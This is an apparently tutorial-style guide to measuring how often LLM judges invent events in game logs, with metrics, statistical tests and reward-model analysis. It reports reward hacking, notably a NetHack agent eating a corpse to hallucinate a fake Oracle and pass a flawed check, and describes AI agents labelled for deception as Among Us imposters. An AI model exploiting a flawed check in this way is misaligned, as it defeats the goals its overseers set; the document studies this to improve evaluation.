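| Health goes from 14 to 11 | The hero lost at least 3 points | What caused the loss |
| Gold goes from 0 to 3 | The hero gained gold | Whether it came from the floor or from selling something |
| A new item is in the inventory | The hero obtained it | Whether the hero found it or bought it |
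| Experience rises | The hero did something that earns experience | That it was a kill, since consulting the Oracle also earns experience |
| Position changes | The hero is somewhere else | Whether the hero walked or teleported |

An unchanged value can show that an event didn't happen. In the expanded five-entry record, the hero's experience stays the same, which rules out a kill by the hero but not by the kitten, because the hero earns no experience for what a pet kills. The record is therefore enough to answer "Did the player kill the newt?" but not "Did the newt die?", and a test set should treat these as separate questions.

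Two changes within one step can also cancel out. If a monster takes 3 points of health and a potion restores them, health is the same before and after the step. Cancellation is more likely when a single keypress covers many turns, such as when the hero runs down a corridor. The program can use the game's turn counter to identify long steps and mark them as less certain.

Some events leave no trace in the observations. If the kitten kills something in another room, the message and the hero's figures may not show it. The observations also don't contain the player's reasons. A hero who walks away from a newt may be fleeing or have somewhere else to go. For questions like these, the correct label is "cannot tell", and a judge that gives that answer should get credit.

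### Validators for a particular task

A validator checks whether one goal has been met, such as "the agent has collected 20 oak logs". For *MineNPC-Task*, Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) gathered 44 requests for goals like this from experienced Minecraft players playing alongside an AI agent. The system breaks the requests into 216 subtasks and gives each one a success criterion.

After a subtask, the validator compares the agent's inventory, equipment and position with what they were before it. It also checks nearby blocks and creatures and recent chat, then returns a pass or a fail with a short reason. It can't use administrator commands or information about distant parts of the map. In sessions with eight players, the agent, running on GPT-4o, failed 71 of the 216 subtasks.

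How much a validator can check depends on the subtask. For "Collect 4 lanterns", it only has to count lanterns. "Mine 5 cobblestone blocks using golden pickaxe" is harder, because the inventory would change in the same way if the agent took five cobblestones from a chest. The validator would also have to confirm that five blocks had disappeared from the landscape while the agent held the golden pickaxe. It can't check "Select suitable location to build the pyramid" from the game's state, because the state doesn't define what is suitable.

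The validators that Mohan Doss and colleagues call machine-checkable seem to rely at least partly on a language model. The prompt addresses a "Validation AI Agent", and the output includes a confidence score from 0 to 10. Fixed code that subtracts one count of oak logs from another would need neither a prompt nor a confidence score. The paper doesn't compare the validators' verdicts with people's, so their accuracy is unknown. A developer who used verdicts like these as ground truth would be checking one language model against another, and both might make the same mistake, such as assuming that an agent standing at an open chest had taken the pickaxe.

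*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does use fixed code to compare final states. It tests agents that carry out tasks in simulated phone apps, often using information from pictures. Each task lists the database entries that the agent should create, change or delete. The code compares the actual changes with this list and gives partial credit for near misses. If the agent changes a part of the database that the task doesn't involve, the score is zero.

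An agent can make mistakes and still reach a nearly correct final state. Among runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on this comparison, a language model judge still failed 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude 4.5 Opus's. The usual reasons were missed instructions, wrong information and unintended changes. Some of these faults were in the final state, since a run can score 0.8 despite a wrong name or an extra entry. A game validator that awards partial credit has the same problem, so its score should not count as proof that every part of a goal was met.

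Validators need testing too. Ma and colleagues ran each task with an agent that had been told the expected result. If even that agent failed, the task or the check might be faulty. Three experts then reviewed the tasks, including those the agent had passed, in case it had passed by accident. Of 300 tasks, they corrected about 50 and removed 42, even though all 300 had already been through automatic quality filters. A game developer can test a validator in a similar way with two scripted runs, one that reaches the goal and one that narrowly misses it.

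### The Oracle that wasn't there

The hallucinated Oracle in Motif's experiments shows how a check can be wrong even when ordinary code runs it. Hallucination here is a condition the hero gets in NetHack from eating certain things, not a language model inventing events. While it lasts, monsters appear as other characters.

The Oracle lives below the fifth level of the dungeon, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30%, but their agent succeeded by eating the yellow mold's corpse and waiting for a false Oracle, almost always on the first level. This was still difficult, because the agent had to survive thousands of turns before it met a mold, and then avoid attacking nearby monsters even if they attacked it.

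The environment accepted this because it checks a nearby character's apparent identity, not its real one. The depth figure would have exposed the problem without anyone watching the games, since nobody can meet the Oracle on level 1. Comparing a validator with a second measure that should agree with it is an easy way to find such mistakes.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested a corrected version of the task, in which success counts only if the hero isn't hallucinating. Their agent still did well, but its success rate was lower. The corrected check closes this loophole, but it gives no credit to a hero who reaches the actual Oracle while hallucinating. The engine stores each monster's true kind, so a check that read this directly would avoid both errors.

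| Check | Hallucinated Oracle on level 1 | Real Oracle, hero hallucinating |
|---|---|---|
| A nearby character looks like the Oracle | Wrongly accepts | Accepts only if the Oracle happens to look like itself |
| The same, and the hero isn't hallucinating | Rejects | Wrongly rejects |
| The engine lists a nearby monster as the Oracle | Rejects | Accepts |

The right answer for a language model judge depends on the record it is given. NetHack displays "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen while the hero is hallucinating, so a judge that sees the whole screen has reason to doubt that the Oracle is real and should answer that it can't tell. A judge that gets only the messages may not have this warning. A test set therefore needs one label for what the record supports and another for what happened.

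### Scores and achievements

A NetHack score combines gold, kills, depth and other things into one number. If the score rises at step 3, the player did something that earns points, but the increase could fit either a report of gold or a report of a kill. Scores are more useful for rejecting claims. If a judge reports a large haul of gold but the score hardly moved, the report is probably wrong.

At the end of a game, NetHack can record achievements such as killing Medusa. The record shows whether the player killed her, but not when or how, so it can't confirm a judge's account of the fight. A final result is even less informative about individual events. In a game of deception, it shows which side won but not which of the players' statements were lies.

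### Labels from people

Human labels are necessary when the game's stored values don't contain the answer. Labels from people who see only the same record as the judge show what a careful reader could conclude from it. If the labellers also know hidden facts about the game, their labels can show what actually happened.

Ma and colleagues had three experts in tool-using agents independently label the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations, as a pass or a fail without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each expert received the same information as the judge: its instructions, the criteria for completing the task and the list of changes in the apps' databases. They looked for differences from the expected changes, traced the causes through the run and decided whether the agent had broken the criteria. The majority vote became the reference label.

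This design makes disagreements easier to interpret. The experts passed 44 of the runs and the judge passed 34, and the difference can't be due to one side having better evidence. But the experts can't correct for something missing from the record, and they may pick up assumptions from the judge's instructions. If the instructions included the question "How did the player defeat the guard?", the experts might also assume that the guard was defeated. It would be safer to have them list the events before they see the judge's question.

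In the same study, only one person labelled whether the simulated user in each run had behaved plausibly. With one labeller, we can't tell a difficult case from a careless answer. At least two people should label each gameplay record, even in a small set, and a third should settle disagreements.

In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the labeller has more information than the models under test. The paper's dataset, MIDA, contains 2,360 statements from recorded sessions of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a party game in which players hide their roles. Some roles act at night, when the other players have their eyes closed. The Robber, for example, can swap cards with another player. The next day, the players argue about who the werewolves are, then vote.

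The starting and final roles don't always reveal what happened in between, so people first recorded each night action, including whose card the Robber took. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled every statement using the roles, night actions, votes and rules. The labels depend on what the speaker knew at the time. If K is the speaker's knowledge and φ is the statement, the rule is:

- True if K implies φ.
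- False if K implies that φ is not the case.
- Neutral otherwise, which includes guesses, opinions and questions.

A player who saw a Villager card and reports it is telling the truth, even if someone has since swapped the card. A correct guess that someone is a werewolf is labeled "neutral", because the player had no basis for it. The same rule works for a gameplay judge if K is the record. A claim is supported if the record implies it, contradicted if the record implies the opposite, and unsupported otherwise.

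People reviewed the labels on a random 20% of the statements in one part of MIDA and left 96.6% of them unchanged. This figure may overstate how reliable the labels are. The reviewers started from Gemini's labels instead of writing their own, and people may leave a plausible label alone. Also, 84.5% of the statements in that part are neutral, so even a labeller that always answered "neutral" would agree with the reviewers most of the time. The reviewers changed only five or six labels out of about 164, but if most of those statements were true or false rather than neutral, the labels that matter for detecting lies would be clearly less reliable than 96.6%.

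The reviewed part contains 819 statements by mostly inexperienced players. The other 1,541 statements, for which the paper describes no similar review, come from YouTube videos of experienced players. The experienced players lied more, with 51.6% of statements about their identity labelled false, compared with 18.9% in the reviewed part.

Hidden facts still made a large difference to the model's performance. When Kang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro without the roles and night actions, it matched only 26.0% of the labels for true and false statements in the beginners' games. The labelling and testing prompts were different, so the missing facts may not explain all of the gap. But the result is a good reason to give labellers, human or model, the game's hidden state when the aim is to establish what happened.

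### Test records with known answers

A developer can also edit a record so that they know the correct answer in advance. This doesn't require engine access or a panel of labellers. Every test in the table uses the five-entry record except the last, which uses any two records.

| Test | Edit | Honest answer | What a wrong answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty record | Replace every entry with "no message appeared" | "The record shows no events." | Any event the judge reports is invented |
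| Event deleted | Replace the swap with the kitten at step 5 with "no message appeared" | "No entry shows a swap with the kitten." | A reported swap is invented |
| Event planted | Put "$ - 3 gold pieces." at step 3 | "The player picked up gold at step 3." | Leaving out the gold is a missed event |
| Actors exchanged | Change "You hit the newt." to "The newt bites!" | "The newt attacked the player." | Reversing the attack is a misread event |
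| Pair swapped | Show the same two records in the opposite order | The same record wins, or "none" both times | The order affects the verdict |

An honest judge shouldn't claim from the empty record that the player did nothing. Most NetHack screens have no message, so the hero may have walked some distance during those five steps. The judge can only report that the record shows no events. If the record also has columns for position and gold, the developer has to keep those values constant or remove them, because the judge could correctly report a change in position as an event.

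Pairs of identical messages are another easy test, since neither message can show more progress than the other. Klissarov and colleagues labelled these pairs without calling the model, which saved computing time but left between 25,000 and 50,000 questions with known answers unused. By sending a few hundred of them to the judge, they could have measured how often it preferred one message to an exact copy. They could also have checked whether it invented events in its written analyses of pairs in which both messages were empty.

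A developer who deletes an event from a log also has to remove its traces. If the developer deletes "You kill the newt!" but a later entry mentions a newt corpse, a judge can reasonably infer that the newt died. The developer should also show the judge the original log in a separate conversation, because a judge that always denies that the event happened would pass the deletion test.

A planted event should include a detail that the judge is unlikely to guess. Gold is common in NetHack, so a judge might report it without reading the entry. Asking for the step and the amount makes a correct guess much less likely. If the record has a gold column, it has to rise by 3 at the same step. Leaving it at 0 creates a different test, in which the record contradicts itself and an honest judge should say so.

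Swapping the actors in a log tests whether the judge takes who did what from the text or relies on the usual roles. Heroes attack newts in most NetHack games, so a judge that assumes this may describe the original log correctly without using its wording. In a log with several named characters, the developer can swap two names throughout, and the judge's account should then attribute each of those characters' actions to the other.

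Judges can be tested by swapping the order of a pair of records, even when no one knows which record is better. If the judge prefers record 1 at first, it should prefer record 2 after the swap, because the same record is now in second place. A judge that answers "1" both times is responding at least partly to position. Passing this test shows only that the judge is consistent, since it could prefer the worse record both times.

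These edits test whether a judge's claims match its record, not whether they are true of the game, because the planted gold never existed. The edits can also produce records that the game could not, such as a swap with a kitten that was on another level, so someone who knows NetHack should read a sample before the test begins. To test both, the developer can create the event in the game instead. NetHack's debug mode can create chosen monsters and objects, so a script can put gold in front of the hero, have the hero pick it up and check the gold counter to confirm the pickup.

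## Measuring how often the judge invents events

Developers who have ground truth for a set of records can measure the judge mostly by counting. What they count matters, because a judge can agree with the labels 90% of the time and still be wrong about almost half of the events it reports.

### Four counts and four rates

The developer compares the judge's report with the labels and sorts the events into four counts:

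- C: events the judge reported correctly
- M: misread events
- I: invented events
- O: missed events

The judge reported C + M + I events, and the record contains C + M + O events relevant to the question. The last column of the table uses the five-entry record and treats the jackal corpse as relevant.

| Rate | Formula | Five-entry record |
|---|---|---|
| Invented-event rate | I / (C + M + I) | 1/4 = 25% |
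| Missed-event rate | O / (C + M + O) | 1/4 = 25% |
| Precision | C / (C + M + I) | 2/4 = 50% |
| Recall | C / (C + M + O) | 2/4 = 50% |

Precision is the share of the judge's reports that are correct. Recall is the share of relevant events that the judge reported correctly. The misread newt lowers both, although it counts as neither invented nor missed.

A judge can avoid inventing events by reporting few or none. If the judge had reported only the swap with the kitten, its invented-event rate would have been 0 and its precision 100%, but it would have missed three of the four relevant events. A prompt that only makes the judge more cautious can therefore seem to fix the invention problem unless the developer also reports the missed-event rate.

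Some developers count the records that contain at least one invented event. This is simpler but penalises long reports, because every extra claim is another chance to invent something. When two prompts produce reports of different lengths, developers need to compare them by claim as well as by record.

### Two judges with 89% agreement

Many judges return yes or no instead of a list of events. Precision and recall still apply, but most papers report overall agreement first, which can hide large differences.

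*TactiNavi* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that advises players of a commercial open-world game. A language model judges whether each of the coach's replies is correct, given the player's characters and resources and the game's rules. The judge agreed with human experts on 89.0% of 154 replies.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in 26 purpose-built iPhone apps. Its judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, reads a whole run and decides whether the agent completed the task. On 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the judge agreed with people 89.1% of the time.

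| | Liu and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge has to find | Incorrect replies | Completed tasks |
| Share of cases, according to people | 12.3% | 40.6% |
| Agreement | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 55.6% | 88.0% |
| Recall | 52.6% | 84.6% |

The precision and recall for the phone judge follow from the paper's counts of its errors.

The coaching judge found only about half of the incorrect replies, and almost half of the replies it flagged were correct. Its figures are consistent with 10 errors caught, 9 errors missed, 8 false alarms and 127 replies that both the judge and the experts called correct. Those 127 replies account for nearly all of its agreement with the experts. A judge that called every reply correct would have agreed with the experts 87.7% of the time while finding no errors.

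Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the experts and the judge use each label. The experts called 12.3% of the replies incorrect and the judge 11.7%, so they would agree by chance on 0.123 × 0.117 + 0.877 × 0.883 = 0.789 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.890 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.48. The judge that always answers "correct" gets a kappa of 0.

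Invented events are usually rare too, so a test of whether a second model can spot them in a judge's reports will have the same problem.

Liu and colleagues also combined the judge with four checks in ordinary code, one of which tested whether the coach recommended only characters available to the player. A reply had to pass both the judge and the code, so the checks could only add to the replies flagged. Agreement fell to 85.7% and kappa to 0.42. The published figures are consistent with the checks catching one more real error and raising six more false alarms, which would put precision at 44% and recall at 58%.

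This result is a reason not to assume that code improves a judge, but it doesn't prove that the checks were wrong. The experts agreed only moderately well on correctness, with a kappa of 0.69 on a larger set, and may have overlooked or forgiven some problems that the code flagged. Reading the extra alarms would show whether they did. The judge also raised more false alarms on long replies and missed more errors in short ones, so changing the length of what it reads could change both rates.

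### Six judges on the same phone runs

To see how much the choice of judge matters, Jang and colleagues gave the same 128 runs to five more models.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

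People passed 52 of the runs, or 40.6%, according to the error counts, although one of the paper's tables gives 35.2%.

GPT-5.4 has the lowest kappa, and the paper calls it the worst judge, but it accepted only one failed run, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini accepted six. GPT-5.4's weakness was rejecting 27 of the 52 real successes. Its precision was about 96% and its recall about 48%, so a developer who cared only about avoiding invented successes would choose GPT-5.4 despite its low kappa.

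The same paper shows that how a judge reads a record can increase false reports. Each task has a list of criteria, and the labelled runs have 1,094 in total. The standard judge read each run as a whole. A variant examined each screenshot separately, along with the agent's action and reasoning, and counted a criterion as met if any one step seemed to show it.

People found about two thirds of the criteria met and roughly 360 unmet. The judge that read whole runs wrongly accepted 79 of the unmet criteria, or 22%, and the variant wrongly accepted 188, or about half. Yet overall agreement on the criteria was only slightly lower for the variant, at 81% compared with 86%.

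A run can have up to 50 steps, and at each one the variant may make a false report that nothing later cancels. A gameplay judge that reads a long log in sections and combines its findings faces the same risk. The developer should therefore measure the error rate of the final combined report, which can be high even when the rate for single sections is low.

### Labelling deception in 48 game logs

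*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim et al., 2026) uses a judge on a much harder problem. AI agents play a Minecraft version of Among Us, in which two hidden imposters try to kill the other six players without being identified. The judge must find every deception by an imposter and assign it to one of 23 types, such as faking a task or inventing an alibi.

The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reads each game in two passes. In one, it gets the full log and looks only for physical deception, such as fleeing after a kill. In the other, it gets the players' meetings and their reasons for voting, and looks only for verbal deception. The split shortens the prompts and reduces interference between the two kinds of evidence. For each act of deception it reports, the judge must give the step, the player and a verbatim quotation.

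Two of the paper's authors labelled the games independently. The paper reports the following results for 48 logs, but states that the second annotator's labels were available for only 10 of the games.

| Comparison | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 0.792 | 0.805 |
| Human with judge | 0.709 | 0.783 |

Kappa is a sensible choice here because every combination of a step and a type of deception counts as a separate yes or no, and nearly all of the answers are no. A judge that found nothing would therefore have very high plain agreement. The agreement between people also provides a reference point for the judge's score. This judge came within 0.08 of the agreement between two people, while the coaching judge was 0.21 below the agreement between its experts.

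Neither kappa nor F1 separates invention from omission. A judge with 90% precision and 69% recall has an F1 of 0.78, and so does one with 69% precision and 90% recall. The developer of a gameplay judge needs to know whether it mostly misses events, like the first, or mostly invents them, like the second.

The logs also contain unusually good evidence of intent, because the agents attach private notes to many of their actions, such as "I will fake a mission to blend in and avoid suspicion." A judge of human play would have to infer that intent from movement alone, so it would probably agree with people less often.

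### Comparing two prompts on the same records

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer gives a judge 400 records under a neutral prompt, then gives it the same records with the sentence "Use only the record." added to the prompt. The judge invents events in 48 records (12%) under the neutral prompt and in 28 (7%) under the longer one.

| | Longer prompt: invention | Longer prompt: none | Total |
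|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt: invention | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Neutral prompt: none | 12 | 340 | 352 |
| Total | 28 | 372 | 400 |

The 16 records with an invention under both prompts and the 340 with none under either don't favour one prompt over the other. The evidence is in the other 44, where the prompts led to different results. If the added sentence made no difference, those 44 should split about evenly. They split 32 to 12. McNemar's test measures how surprising that is:

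(32 − 12)² / (32 + 12) = 400 / 44 = 9.1

If the prompts were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a value of 9.1 or higher about 0.3% of the time.

The size of the improvement matters as well. The difference is 20 / 400, or 5 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(44 − 20² / 400) / 400 = √43 / 400 = 0.0164,

and 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 8.2 points. The improvement is probably real, but it could be small. Treating the two sets of results as if they came from different records would give a wider interval, about 1.0 to 9.0 points, because it ignores the fact that some records are hard under both prompts.

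The developer should repeat the calculation for missed events, in case the longer prompt has only made the judge quieter.

Comparing the neutral prompt with each of the other four prompts described earlier gives four chances of getting a significant result by chance. Liu and colleagues use Holm's correction for sets of tests like this. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 4, the next below 0.05 / 3, and so on until one fails. The p-value here, 0.003, would pass even the strictest of these limits.

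### When the count is zero

Suppose a judge invents no events in 100 records. If it invents events in a share r of all records, the chance of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when r is 2.95%, so the judge could still be inventing events in nearly 3% of all records.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. After n records without an invention, the upper limit is about 3 / n. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 such records. The developer should also state how many events the judge reported in those records, because a judge that reported almost nothing had little opportunity to invent any.

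A zero can also come from the software around the judge. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. By the rule of three, the gate's recall could be at most about 13%.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate passed all 125. The gate failed a conversation only when the agent did not answer or broke a hard-coded rule. It did not use the judge's scores or notes, so a pass did not mean that the judge had suspected no bugs.

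If a script counts invented events by searching reports for certain words, a count of zero may mean that the search is broken. Before trusting a zero, the developer can run a report with a known invented event through the whole process and confirm that the count rises by one.

### From reported to true frequency

Developers often want to know how common an event is in thousands of unlabelled records. The judge's count can be far off even when the judge is fairly accurate. The following numbers are made up.

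A judge decides whether the player picked up gold in each record. Its sensitivity (the same as recall for a yes-or-no question like this) is 0.90, so it reports gold in 90% of the records where the player picked some up. Its specificity is also 0.90, so it reports no gold in 90% of the records where the player didn't pick any up. The judge reports gold in 20% of a new set of records.

Those reports come from two sources, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. If θ is the true frequency and p the reported one,

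p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first part is gold that the judge reported correctly, and the second is false reports from records without gold. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. With 2,000 records, the expected counts are:

| | Judge reports gold | Judge reports none | Total |
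|---|---|---|---|
| Player picked up gold | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Player didn't | 175 | 1,575 | 1,750 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

The judge classifies 90% of the records correctly, but 175 of its 400 reports of gold, or about 44%, are false. Records without gold are seven times as common as records with it, so even a small error rate on them produces many false reports. If half of the records contained gold, only 10% of the same judge's reports would be false. Some of the false reports may be misread events, so the developer has to read a sample to estimate how many are invented.

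Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show which way the raw count errs. It is too high when the true frequency is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low when it is above. For the gold judge, the dividing line is 50%, so its raw counts overstate every event that occurs in fewer than half of the records. That includes most of the interesting ones in NetHack.

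The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled records, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an interval for the true frequency that accounts for this. If the two values of 0.90 came from 100 labelled records with gold and 100 without, the interval would run from about 4% to 18%. Nearly nine tenths of that uncertainty comes from the records without gold, so the developer should label more of those next. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten records of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two kinds.

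*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If both were 0.55, the formula would divide by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the reported frequency would become an error of ten percentage points in the corrected frequency. The correction fails for the food-ordering gate, which never flags anything. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero.

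The formula can also give a negative result, such as −2.5% if the gold judge reported gold in 8% of records. Chance could explain a small negative value, but the specificity may also be higher on the new records than on the labelled ones.

Even when the correction works, it only fixes the total count. It can't show which 175 of the 400 reports are false, so it doesn't help someone who needs to act on a single report.

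### Repeated runs

A judge can invent gold in one run and not in the next, even with the same record and prompt. Liu and colleagues show that this variation can easily mislead. When they reran their unchanged coach on the same requests, 38.4% of the replies that had been wrong came out right. Overall correctness rose by only 0.6 percentage points, because nearly as many correct replies became wrong.

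A developer might collect the 48 records for which the judge invented events under the neutral prompt and try a new prompt on those alone. Some would have no inventions this time even if the new prompt made no difference. Both prompts need a fresh run on the full set, including the records that had no inventions before. One of the coach's updates improved correctness by 25.0 points on the replies it was meant to fix but reduced it by 20.8 points on other replies it affected.

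Running each prompt five times on every record shows how consistently the inventions recur. The developer can then average the runs for each record, so that a record with an invention in one run out of five counts as 0.2. The sample size is still 400 records, even though five runs produce 2,000 replies. Liu and colleagues restricted their McNemar tests to replies with the same outcome in both runs, but a gameplay test shouldn't do that, because it would leave out the inventions that appear in only some runs.

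### Several records from one game

The calculations above assume that the records are independent, but records from the same game often aren't. For instance, if the hero is hallucinating, dozens of consecutive entries may mislead the judge in the same way.

A standard approximation is that the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of records per game and ρ is the correlation between the results of records from the same game. If the 400 records came from 40 games, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.2, the factor would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the test would be about as informative as 143 independent records. In the extreme case where every record from a game gives the same result, 100 clean records from ten games are only ten observations, and the upper limit on the invented-event rate rises from 3% to about 26%.

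Liu and colleagues handle this with a clustered bootstrap, which also works for gameplay:

1. Draw games at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some games will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the records and repeated runs from each game drawn.
3. Calculate the difference between the two prompts.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

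It's usually better to label a few records from many games than many records from a few.

### After a change of model

An error rate applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of record used to measure it. A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily better, as GPT-5.4 showed by rejecting 27 successes, so the developer should run the labelled test set again before switching judges.

Changing the model that plays the game can matter just as much. As a judge of phone tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini had a kappa of 0.77 on runs by Claude Opus 4.6, 0.60 on its own runs and 0.49 on runs by Gemini 3 Flash. Jang and colleagues had only 32 labelled runs for each of the last two, so these figures are uncertain. Ahn and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested five judges on Among Us games played by two different models.

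| Judge | Kappa, games by GPT-4.1-mini | Kappa, games by Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.709 | 0.623 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.677 | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.315 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.552 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.440 |
| Second human | 0.792 | 0.827 |

All five judges did worse on the games by Qwen, although the two people agreed slightly more on them. The ranking also changed. Kimi-K2.5 overtook Qwen, and GPT-5.4 fell from third place to last. The second column covers only two games, so it can't establish a new ranking, but it is a good reason not to assume that a ranking from one set of games applies to another.

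This also limits the correction for true frequency. According to Lee and colleagues, the correction still works if the event is more or less common in the new records than in the labelled ones. But it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* identifies this as the assumption behind reusing one set of labels for several models. The assumption can fail when a new agent plays in an unfamiliar style or a game update rewords the messages.

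A company can also update a model without changing its name or telling its users. Ahn and colleagues chose an open-weight judge partly because they can keep the exact weights and run them again later. A developer who relies on a commercial model can record its version and regularly retest it on a small labelled set. That set has to stay separate from the records used to write the prompt. Liu and colleagues kept the two separate by choosing the judge's instructions on replies from one period and measuring its accuracy on replies from another.

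## Deciding whether the judge is good enough for rewards or rankings

How many errors a developer can tolerate depends on how the judge's output is used. Someone who reads a description can check a doubtful claim and ignore it if it is wrong. In a ranking, errors do little harm if they affect every agent equally. In training, an agent changes its play to earn more reward from the judge, so a judging mistake that was rare in the test records can become common.

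### From preferences to rewards

Motif's reward model turns the judge's choices between messages into a number, r, for each message. Klissarov and colleagues train it so that the gap between two numbers predicts the judge's choice. The predicted probability that the judge prefers message 1 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−gap), where gap = r₁ − r₂.

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2.20 gives 0.90. Training adjusts the numbers to minimize the average loss.

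| Judge's label | Loss | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −log P | Raising r₁ above r₂ |
| 2 | −log (1 − P) | Raising r₂ above r₁ |
| None | −½ log P − ½ log (1 − P) | Making r₁ and r₂ equal |

A "none" therefore counts as half a vote for each message, which is how Zheng and colleagues write the same loss in ONI. Suppose the judge answers "1" in 60% of comparisons between two messages, "2" in 10% and "none" in 30%. The learned preference for the first message is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10 between the two. Without the "none" labels, the preference would be 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 and the gap 1.79. Abstaining shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse it, so it is safer than guessing.

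Klissarov and colleagues process the rewards further before the agent gets them. After rescaling, they set every reward below the median to zero. They then divide the rest by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game.

The threshold removes the noise among low rewards, but also some useful information. Messages about kicking the kitten rank near the bottom, so the agent gets zero reward for kicking it, when this could have been a penalty. The threshold also doesn't remove messages that the judge mistakenly ranks in the top half. The published list of highly ranked messages includes "You kill the newt!", but also "It's a wall." and "The black naga hatchling bites!", neither of which shows progress.

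Dividing a message's reward by the cube of its count limits how much an agent can gain from repetition. A message earns its full reward the first time, an eighth of it the second time and a 27th the third time, and the total stays below 1.21 times the first reward no matter how often the message repeats. This limits the damage from one wrongly rewarded message, but not from many different messages that the judge overrates for the same reason.

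Results were similar across a wide range of settings for both steps, but Motif failed without the division. The judge had encouraged the agent to use armour and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack, but this version of the task didn't include the necessary actions. The agent got stuck in endless loops trying to use them, so unlimited repetition can spoil training even when the judge is right.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

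Suppose an error-free judge would prefer message A to message B in 90% of comparisons, and that 10% of its labels flip at random. The reward model then learns a preference of

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82.

The gap is log(P / (1 − P)), so it falls from 2.20 to 1.52. A still has the higher reward, and will as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

Errors that always favour the same message are more dangerous. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical judge that picks the worse message in 20% of comparisons, whatever the right answer is.

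| Errors in the labels | Preference learned when the true one is 0.90 | Preference learned when the true one is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 (gap 2.20) | 0.60 (gap 0.41) |
| 10% random flips | 0.82 (gap 1.52) | 0.58 (gap 0.32) |
| 20% random flips | 0.74 (gap 1.05) | 0.56 (gap 0.24) |
| 20% in favour of the worse message | 0.72 (gap 0.94) | 0.48 (gap −0.08) |

The two types of error have similar effects when one message is clearly better. But when two messages are close in quality, one-sided errors can reverse their order, and the agent then learns to seek out the worse one.

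The preference for longer messages that Klissarov and colleagues noticed is a one-sided error, and they warn that it may make the reward worse. An agent could learn to seek situations that produce long messages, whether or not those situations help it.

Invented events are probably one-sided too. At a temperature of 0.1, a judge that invents a kill when it reads "You hit the newt." will tend to do so every time, and each invention favours the same message. The developer can check for such errors by counting the judge's mistakes for and against each kind of message on pairs with known answers. If the counts are roughly equal, the errors are probably random.

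Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not one-sided ones. Both NetHack systems, Motif and ONI, also seem to have more labels than they need. Motif's results dropped only slightly when Klissarov and colleagues cut the data from 500,000 pairs to about 100,000. The version of ONI that trains a small model on yes-or-no labels got comparable results when Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels. A developer could therefore label fewer messages and use the saved computing time to run a more accurate judge or check its quotations.

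### The reworded request

The rewording experiment in the Motif paper shows that a small change to the judge can affect what an agent learns. Klissarov and colleagues labelled the same pairs with the default request and with the reworded one, then trained agents on each set of labels.

On the score task, they found no significant difference between the two requests, whether or not the agents also received the game's own reward. On the oracle task, the agent learned the trick of hallucinating the Oracle with the default request, but learned to go down the dungeon and find the real one with the reworded request.

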